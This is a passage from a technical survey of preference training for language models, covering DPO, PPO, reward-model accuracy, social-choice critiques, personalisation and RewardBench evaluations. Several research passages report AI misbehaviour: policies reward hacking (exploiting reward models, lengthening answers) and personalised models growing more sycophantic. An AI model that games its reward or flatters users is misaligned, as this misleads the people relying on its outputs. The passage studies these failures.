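If the chosen response has a reward 0.5 higher than the rejected one and β is 0.1, the best policy raises the log-ratio of chosen to rejected by 5. A log-ratio of −8 under the reference model then becomes −3, so the policy is still about 20 times as likely to give the rejected response. Starting gaps this large arise easily because log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens, and a shorter response usually has a higher total.

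The derivation doesn't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that DPO and RLHF then pursue different objectives. It uses only changes relative to the reference model, so with accurate preference data and a flexible enough policy, DPO's best log-ratio in this example is also −3. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would prefer the rejected response here too. The condition therefore describes a limitation of both methods. A falling loss means that the policy favours chosen responses more than the reference model did, but it may still favour the rejected ones overall. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that the chosen response must end up more likely than the rejected one.

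### The policy as a reward model

A policy trained with DPO can also score responses through its implicit reward. Several groups found these scores less accurate than those of ordinary reward models, which was puzzling because the two can share the same starting network, data and loss. The only difference is that an ordinary reward model applies a linear head to the network's final internal state, while the implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens.

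One suggested explanation was that the implicit reward model's task is harder because its network must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a set of linked points that visit each point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, the implicit reward model told new pairs apart 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, even though it never generated a correct route.

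The team instead traced the gap to implicit reward models' reliance on particular words. Words that could fill the same place in a sentence compete for probability, so making one more likely can make its synonyms less likely. An ordinary reward model computes its score only from the internal state, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings. In a simple test, the researchers trained both kinds of model on four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing, then tested them on rephrased responses. The ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked only 2% correctly, far below chance.

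The effect was smaller on realistic data, and it did not always favour ordinary reward models. The table shows average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat comparisons.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
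| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The team had predicted that ordinary reward models would lose their advantage on unfamiliar subjects, but did not explain why the implicit ones did better there. When the team trained both kinds on mathematics instead, each was 97% accurate on new pairs from the same dataset. On a second set of mathematics problems written in a different style, the ordinary models were 99% accurate and the implicit ones 52%.

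These figures measure how well the models rank responses they are given. They don't directly show which method trains a better policy, although the same sensitivity to wording could limit what DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs.

### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, and because PPO is sensitive to its settings, their PPO baseline may have been poorly tuned. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Shusheng Xu and colleagues tuned PPO carefully and found that it beat DPO on every task they tried, including competitive programming.

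*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Hamish Ivison and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on the same preference data. PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in general domains. Better preference data mattered more, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. These results favor spending a limited budget on data before taking on the extra work of PPO.

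Part of PPO's advantage may come from training on responses that the current policy generates. In this kind of training, called online, a person, judge or reward model labels the responses as training proceeds. Offline training uses pairs collected in advance, often from other models. PPO is always online, while DPO is usually offline but can be run either way. In 2024 Yunhao Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that online training produced better policies than offline training at equal KL divergence. Neither the quality of the offline data nor how widely it covered possible responses fully explained the difference, and larger policies did not remove it. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling good responses from bad ones, but worse at writing good ones.

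Likelihood displacement suggests one reason. Offline training on "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely, and nothing corrects this because no pair in the dataset contains "Yes". In online training, the model would soon generate "Yes" and have it marked as worse. The same problem appeared in the 2017 Atari experiments when all the comparisons were collected at the start. Generating pairs from the starting model once, before training, is not enough, because the refusal experiment did this and displacement still occurred. Online training also needs a source of labels for the new pairs, so online DPO brings back the separate scorer that DPO was meant to remove.

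The KL penalty is weaker in offline DPO than the derivation suggests. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit, since it enters only through the reference probabilities in the loss. KL divergence is an average over responses that the policy generates, but offline DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on responses in the dataset. The policy can therefore drift from the reference model on other responses without affecting the loss.

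This helps to explain why the 2024 study of scaling laws for direct methods found overoptimisation even though there was no separate reward model to exploit. Quality often began to fall before the end of the first pass through the dataset.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more cautious DPO stage, with a higher β, led to more reward hacking in later online training. A 14-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO at three values of β, and each version was then trained online against three combined reward models. Cumulative reward hacking measured 31 at the lowest β, 43 at the middle one and 146 at the highest. The evidence is thin because three numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The penalty for drift in the online stage also depended on β, so the DPO stage may not have caused the difference. The proposed explanation was that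 a high β leaves a policy with less varied responses, but the randomness of the three policies' outputs was almost identical after DPO.

### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

Developers usually try to make the chosen responses in preference data as good as possible. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used strong models to write them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng et al., 2025) proposes that the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than how good either one is.

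They tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after its fine-tuning stage. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen responses and a smaller model wrote the rejected ones. Training with DPO on these pairs gave an average benchmark score 0.4 points higher than training on the original Tülu 3 preference data. In another version, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the chosen responses. The Llama model was worse than Tülu at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but training Tülu to prefer its responses to even weaker ones raised Tülu's GSM8K score by 5.5 points.

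Imitating a weaker model would normally make a stronger one worse. DPO can avoid this because its loss compares the two responses in each pair. Traits that both small models share appear in both responses and largely cancel, so the stronger model learns mainly from how the better response differs from the worse one. The work on likelihood displacement also suggests choosing pairs whose responses differ clearly, since near-identical pairs caused the harm.

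Ai2 used this idea in its next family of open models, whose data and code it published in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three training stages for the versions that reason in writing before they answer: supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples, DPO on up to 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning with rewards from checkers and an LLM judge. For every DPO prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. No one compared the two responses, because the larger model's is nearly always better.

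The team compared DPO with further fine-tuning on the same chosen responses, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model that had completed the first stage. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| | Average of 10 tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
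| More fine-tuning on chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on chosen and rejected responses | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Fine-tuning on only the chosen responses lowered the score on every test, although the model that wrote them averaged 83.2. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these responses were worse than the ones the model being trained had already learned from. Training on both the chosen and rejected responses raised the average by 2.6 points. The gain came from mathematics, coding and reasoning, while instruction following got worse.

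Another experiment tested whether the DPO stage is still useful when reinforcement learning follows it:

| Training stages | Average of 10 tests |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO alone did better than 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone, and using both did best. Reinforcement learning repaired the damage to instruction following, raising the IFEval score from 75.9 after DPO to 82.3. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences on individual tests mean little. The versions with DPO also had an extra stage of training on text from a strong outside model, and the team did not give the version without that stage more reinforcement learning to compensate. The experiment therefore supports the stage as a whole but can't separate the effect of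 the DPO loss from the effect of the extra data and computation.

When the 7-billion-parameter model had up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the DPO version still solved more problems than the fine-tuned version, so the improvement did not come only from making already likely answers more consistent. This matters for the next stage because reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes finds it.

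DPO made a larger difference to the Olmo models that answer without written reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from 65.1 to 79.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 21.8 to 43.3 on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. Its DPO data also included pairs labelled by an LLM judge and conversations with several turns, and was adjusted to encourage shorter responses. The team tuned the amount of DPO data for both kinds of model, because stopping early gave better results. This fits the finding that models trained with direct methods often peak and then get worse within one pass through the data.

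### DPO in open recipes

When Olmo 3 appeared in November 2025, most open projects that trained reasoning models had dropped preference training. Ettinger and colleagues name one exception, Hugging Face's SmolLM3. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by the Olmo team, SmolLM3 had built its preference pairs with a method very similar to Olmo 3's. The post defends DPO as "highly iterable, cheap, and stable" despite its critics. Much of DPO's appeal is that it takes less computation. Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model originally took about 15 days, and most of the computation went into generating responses, which offline DPO doesn't do during training.

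The later Olmo 3.1 models kept the DPO stage. In an October 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues still listed DPO as a standard technique, along with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. That listing doesn't show how many of 2026's open models were trained with DPO. The strongest published evidence for keeping the stage still comes from the Olmo experiments, on models of 7 and 32 billion parameters.

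## People who disagree and the single score, 2023 to 2026

DPO does not use a separate reward model, but it keeps the main assumption of reward models that each response to a prompt has the same single score for everybody. When people want different things, training has to combine their choices into that score. From 2023, researchers worked out which rule the standard loss uses to combine them and proposed alternatives.

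### A minority of 45%

If 55% of raters prefer response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. This gap is the same whether the other 45% find A slightly dull or think it harmful, because a comparison records only which response a rater chose, not how strongly they preferred it.

A gap of 0.2 is a fair record of a close vote, but training magnifies it. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the best policy gives A this often:

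| β | Share of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |
| 0.02 (the value used for InstructGPT) | over 99.9% |

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many developers reduce the votes on each pair of responses to a majority label before training. If most voters prefer response A to response B, the data then look as if all of them did, and training keeps widening the gap between the two responses' scores.

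With three responses, majorities can form a cycle that no set of scores reproduces, even if every voter is consistent. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
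| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8). If each pair gets the same number of comparisons, the closest Bradley–Terry fit gives C a score of 0.12, B 0.06 and A −0.17. These scores reverse two of the three majority preferences, because they put B above A and C above B.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) identified the rule behind this result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They proved that, with hidden context, standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over the other responses in the comparison set. In the example, it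 is 54% for C, 52% for B and 43% for A.

At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the response's score, so a response that wins more often on average must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. In a real network the scores share parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear head on fixed internal vectors can then reverse even a unanimous preference.

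The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that a narrow majority loves, which is often what a developer wants. Critics say it rewards blandness. It also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants and could mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Say 80% of users are too well off to qualify and lose 1 point of satisfaction from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 points. A response that mentions the grants raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points but loses 80% of comparisons, so training discourages it.

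No algorithm can reliably recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone, because the same votes are compatible with different averages. The ranking learned from comparisons does match average satisfaction if people's differences act like the same random noise on every response. Average satisfaction is not always a better goal, since it gives most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences.

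The Borda count also depends on which responses are in the comparison set. In the earlier example, 55% of people prefer A to B. If the set also includes a near-copy of B that everyone finds very slightly worse than B, A still wins 55% of its comparisons on average. B now wins 45% against A and 100% against the copy, an average of 72.5%, so it overtakes A although nobody has changed their mind about either. This can easily happen because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but someone must decide which responses count as similar.

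Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the 23-voter example, if two of the nine people whose first choice is B pretended to like C least, C would fall to 50% and B would win.

### How much raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, excluding cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the causes of disagreement; a pair could have several.

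| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

More careful labelling would not remove most of these disagreements, because people can reasonably prefer different responses. For example, two people may differ over which of two recipes for refried beans sounds more like Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". But much of the disagreement is mild. Raters strongly preferred opposite responses on only 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

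Standard reward models do not detect this disagreement. If they did, they would give the two responses in a divisive pair closer scores, but using the score gap to identify divisive pairs worked slightly worse than guessing. An LLM judge was no better on MultiPref, where it picked a winner in 74% of divisive pairs and 73% of pairs on which people agreed.

Disagreement is wider on questions of value. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries, often about the participants' values or controversial topics. Beforehand, participants rated how important various qualities were in a model, from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so people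 disagreed even about whether this matters. All the participants spoke English and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people, so it probably understates disagreement worldwide.

### A distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should output a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, the network gives each response a mean and a variance, and training minimises

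−log Φ((mean of chosen − mean of rejected) / √(variance of chosen + variance of rejected))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the part of the sigmoid. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores. A wide distribution marks a response that people judge differently.

The team tested this on a mix of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with no labels showing which was which. They then gave the reward models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful help, and counted how often the harmful reply scored higher. For the distributional models, they also tried a cautious score, the value that a response's score has only a 1% chance of falling below.

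| Reward model trained on mixed data | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution therefore helped only when the score accounted for its spread. However, the cautious score gives a small group something close to a veto. This is reasonable when the group objects to instructions for a crime, but less so when it objects to a political view or a joke.

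Zhang and colleagues found that the mean-and-variance version, trained with the 2023 loss, spotted divisive pairs only slightly better than chance and was less accurate than ordinary reward models. Their own version also learns from ties and from how strongly each rater preferred a response. It spotted divisive pairs somewhat better and was as accurate as an ordinary model, but it needs datasets that keep every rater's label.

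### A game between policies

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces scores with a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The model can represent a cycle, where most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because it doesn't have to place responses on a single scale. The aim of training is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

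In the 23-voter example, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to give A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%, so C is given least often even though it had the highest Bradley–Terry score. Each of the three responses wins exactly half the time against this mixture.

To approach the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. The policy writes one response to a prompt, and an opponent writes another. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model.
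2. The preference model estimates the probability that a person prefers the policy's response.
3. That probability, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, serves as the reward for updating the policy.

The penalty gives the game a unique equilibrium, which the later algorithms discussed in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) also target. In a test on summaries with PaLM 2 Large as judge, the best version beat a policy trained on an ordinary reward model 60% of the time. A version trained only against itself won 49%, and one trained only against the fixed starting model won 15%. Munos and colleagues warn that this is not a fair comparison of the two approaches, because the policies learned from different scorers.

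Nash learning does not help the 45% minority. A beats B, so without a penalty the equilibrium is always to give A. The method mixes responses only when no single response beats all the others.

Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than standard reward training. Halpern and colleagues survey results on the ratio between the best achievable average satisfaction and the average satisfaction a policy delivers. The bound depends on η, which measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. For large η, the ratio under Nash learning is at most about η/2, and no method that sees a single anonymous comparison from each person can guarantee less. Under standard reward training without a KL penalty, the worst case is at least about η. The bounds get worse as people become more reliable because someone who always picks the response they like better reveals nothing about how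 much better they like it.

More informative data would help any of these methods. One comparison from each person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views, but two from each person are enough under certain assumptions.

### Choosing a voting rule

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should openly choose the rule for combining preferences instead of inheriting one from a loss function. They draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions from individual preferences. In one proposal, a jury ranks several responses to each prompt, and a stated voting rule combines the rankings before they reach the reward model. In another, a model learns to predict each person's ratings from their characteristics. Developers then simulate a representative population and combine the predicted ratings. This could correct for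 a pool of raters that doesn't resemble the people affected.

Theory can't settle which rule to use. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow published a proof about combining rankings of three or more options. Suppose a rule always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two. Arrow showed that such a rule must simply follow one person's ranking. Every other rule gives up one of these properties, and different rules can give very different results. For the 23 voters:

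| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Borda count | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff (drop the option with the fewest first choices and pass on its votes) | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs (ignore the narrowest majority in the cycle) | B, C, A |

The jury proposal also multiplies the cost of labelling, since most datasets have one rater per comparison. Conitzer and colleagues present these schemes as a research agenda and do not test them.

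### Rewards for groups and individuals

Developers can also handle disagreement by using several reward models instead of a single score. They can sort raters into groups and train a model for each, or fit a small set of models whose combined votes match the observed split. If raters split 55% to 45% between A and B, one model would favour A and the other B. This preserves the disagreement, but the developer still has to decide what to show the user. That could be several answers, one picked at random in proportion to the votes, or the one that suits the user's group.

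Full personalisation gives each user their own reward. No user provides enough comparisons to train a whole model, so these methods usually describe a person by a few weights on components that all users share. Researchers had mostly tested them with language models simulating users. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. Two were versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the PRISM ratings. One used ordinary DPO on everyone's preferences, and the other added a short learned code for each user.

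| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating relative to the untuned model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned, with a code for each user | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Untuned Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from training on a varied group of people, and personalisation added only 1.5 points. The prompted models did worst largely because they wrote the shortest answers. The result may understate the potential of personalisation, since each person had rated only a handful of conversations.

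One objection to personalised rewards is that they can entrench flattery. A reward fitted to one person learns whatever that person rewards, including agreement, with no other raters to offset it. In *PRISM-X*, the two tuned models taken together were about half a point more sycophantic on a 10-point scale than the untuned ones. Controlling for length and other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating about 2 points higher. Participants thus rewarded flattery, but pooled training also increased it. The analysis did not measure whether personalisation made it worse. A longer-term worry is that a model tuned to one person narrows what they read and reinforces what they already believe.

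The team also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. Given the real transcripts, GPT-4o recovered the models' average popularity almost exactly but picked the person's favourite of the four only 40% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and participants' own ratings matched their top choice 69% of the time. Simulated raters may therefore be good enough to estimate what a population prefers, but they are a poor test of personalisation.

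### Values from the base model

A reward model's preferences come from its pretrained base model as well as its raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had found that a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

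The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Compared with each other, Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any preference training.

To test whether preference data removes the difference, the team trained pairs of reward models, one on each base, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two close together, and both still differed from a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A pair from other researchers still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though those researchers used a training method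 meant to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its bias too.

These tests mostly used one-word answers, and the team did not train policies against the reward models, so the effect on ordinary responses is uncertain. But changing the voting rule would not remove this kind of bias, because the preference model in Nash learning and the models that predict individual ratings can also start from a pretrained language model.

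## Testing reward models before they are used, 2024 to 2026

Developers need a way to compare reward models when choosing a base model, dataset or loss function. The surest way is to train a policy against each reward model and have people judge the policies, but this is slow and expensive. Reward models were widely used without a common test, and most developers instead measured accuracy on pairs held out from their own preference data. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, pointed out that labellers disagree so often about the pairs in older datasets that accuracy stops rising at 60% to 70%. Newer datasets such as UltraFeedback had no test pairs.

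### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

RewardBench's core set has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The chosen response is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the rejected one. The reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the pair right if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing gets 50% right. The pairs cover ordinary chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. Some safety prompts should be refused, while others only sound dangerous and should be answered.

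Scores on RewardBench rose quickly. Starling-RM-34B ranked first when the benchmark launched in March 2024, according to Ai2's announcement. In a later table by Lambert and colleagues, it scored 81.4 and the new leader, ArmoRM, scored 89.0. By mid-2025 the best models scored above 95.

Many of the RewardBench pairs were easy. Some compared a response from GPT-4 Turbo with one from a 7-billion-parameter model, and 18 of the 20 best open models in that table scored above 90% on ordinary chat. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models used the same base model or very similar training data. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on seven newer tests did not consistently improve.

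*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first version, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which reward models are less likely to have trained on. Most prompts have one right response and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. This format alone can lower a reward model's score considerably. For example, a model that ranks the right response above any single wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time, if its errors were independent.

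The table compares the top model in the June 2025 paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash used as an LLM judge, with an experimental 8-billion-parameter reward model that Liu and colleagues released a month later.

| Domain | Prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 475 | 65.7 | 87.9 |
| Precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u | 160 | 55.3 | 67.8 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
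| Safety | 450 | 90.9 | 97.3 |
| Staying on topic | 495 | 86.7 | 99.2 |
| Ties | 102 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Average | | 77.2 | 86.5 |

The ties domain has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The score gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gap between two right answers, such as "red" and "green", because a policy trained on an arbitrary preference for "red" would learn to answer "red" every time.

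### Does a higher score mean a better policy?

Several groups checked whether test accuracy predicts the quality of the final model. Most report a Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as proxies. The proxies' accuracy on RewardBench prompts correlated with the results of best-of-n at 0.75 and with those of PPO at 0.64. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

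The most informative test pairs for best-of-n contained a middling response and a poor one, while those for PPO contained a very good response and a middling one. PPO moves the policy further than best-of-n does, so the reward model has to reliably compare responses that are already good.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested reward models by having people vote on language models trained with them. They used nine popular reward models to choose preference pairs from the same 128,000 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each set of pairs and put the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes. The best model scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. Four scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

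A reward model's accuracy on earlier Arena votes predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. Using its accuracy in its weakest categories instead of its average accuracy raised the correlation to 0.80, which fits the idea that a policy exploits whatever its reward model judges badly. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. However, the comparison covered only nine models, and Frick and colleagues had deliberately chosen strong ones that were hard to tell apart. Arena votes were also used for both the test and the outcome, so preferences specific to Arena visitors would raise the correlation.

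Malik and colleagues ran the largest comparison, in which 113 reward models chose the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests. RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the results. The correlation may be high partly because the reward models varied widely in quality, and differences between good and bad models are easier to predict than differences among good ones.

Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. The exceptions were reward models that started from a different model than the policy did, some of which had top scores on RewardBench 2 but barely improved the policy. Training the reward model on prompts unlike those used in PPO also hurt. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward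 model to their own starting model instead of downloading that reward model.

Later work supports this caution. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily give a better policy. The reward model's size mattered more. A policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models fit individual users. Its rank correlation was only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, though two earlier personalised tests did worse. *R-Align* (2026) found correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between the accuracy of generative reward models' verdicts and the quality of the trained policies.

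### Accurate scores that teach slowly

These links are weak partly because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that reinforcement learning also needs the scores to be far enough apart. They measure this with reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score for the same prompt. Responses that the policy is unlikely to give contribute little to this variance.

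Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, from best to worst. The policy gives A, B and C about a third of the time each, and D, which is gibberish, one time in a million. Two reward models rank all four correctly, and each model's scores span the full range from 0 to 1.

| | Spread-out scores | Bunched scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.98 |
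| D | 0 | 0 |
| Reward variance | 0.107 | 0.00007 |
| Probability of A after 10 training steps | 77% | 34% |

The second reward model uses almost its whole range to separate gibberish from everything else, which doesn't help train a policy that never writes gibberish. Each training step changes a response's weight in proportion to its probability and to how far its score is above or below the average. Response A scores 0.4 above the average with the first reward model but only 0.01 above it with the second, so training with the second takes about 400 steps to achieve what takes ten with the first. Best-of-n would work equally well with either model.

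A KL penalty makes this worse, because then even unlimited training does not help. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives A 98% of the time with the first reward model and 37% of the time with the second. The standard practice of putting reward models on a common scale before training does not remove the problem, since these two already have the same range.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as 1 / (reward variance)^(1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The limit applies to any reward, including true quality. Variance depends on the policy, so training with the same reward model can improve one policy quickly and another slowly. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues found that the starting model mattered.

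To test the theory, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and treated ArmoRM's scores as true quality. It trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses by other models. A sixth was ArmoRM with its scores moved closer together, so it ranked every pair correctly but had the lowest variance. The policy trained on it improved much more slowly than those trained on the less accurate models. Across the six, the gain in true quality after one pass through the prompts correlated with reward variance at 0.83. The correlation with accuracy was negative, mainly because the team had included a perfectly accurate model designed to produce slow improvement. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

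High variance does not ensure that training improves true quality either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy tested. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own reward, but no matching rise in true quality. In the first experiment, training with some inaccurate reward models improved true quality more than training on true quality directly for the first couple of passes, but longer training ended this advantage and could lower quality.

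The studies disagree on whether test pairs should come from the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the policy's own were poor at training it and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. Their reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong, and wrong labels probably lower accuracy on all responses alike, whereas Razin and colleagues' models were trained on different kinds of responses. Real reward models differ in both ways, so testing on the policy's own responses is safer.

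*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting each ranking error by how much it would harm training, because some errors are harmless and some help. This weighted accuracy usually predicted the trained model's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

### Better preference data

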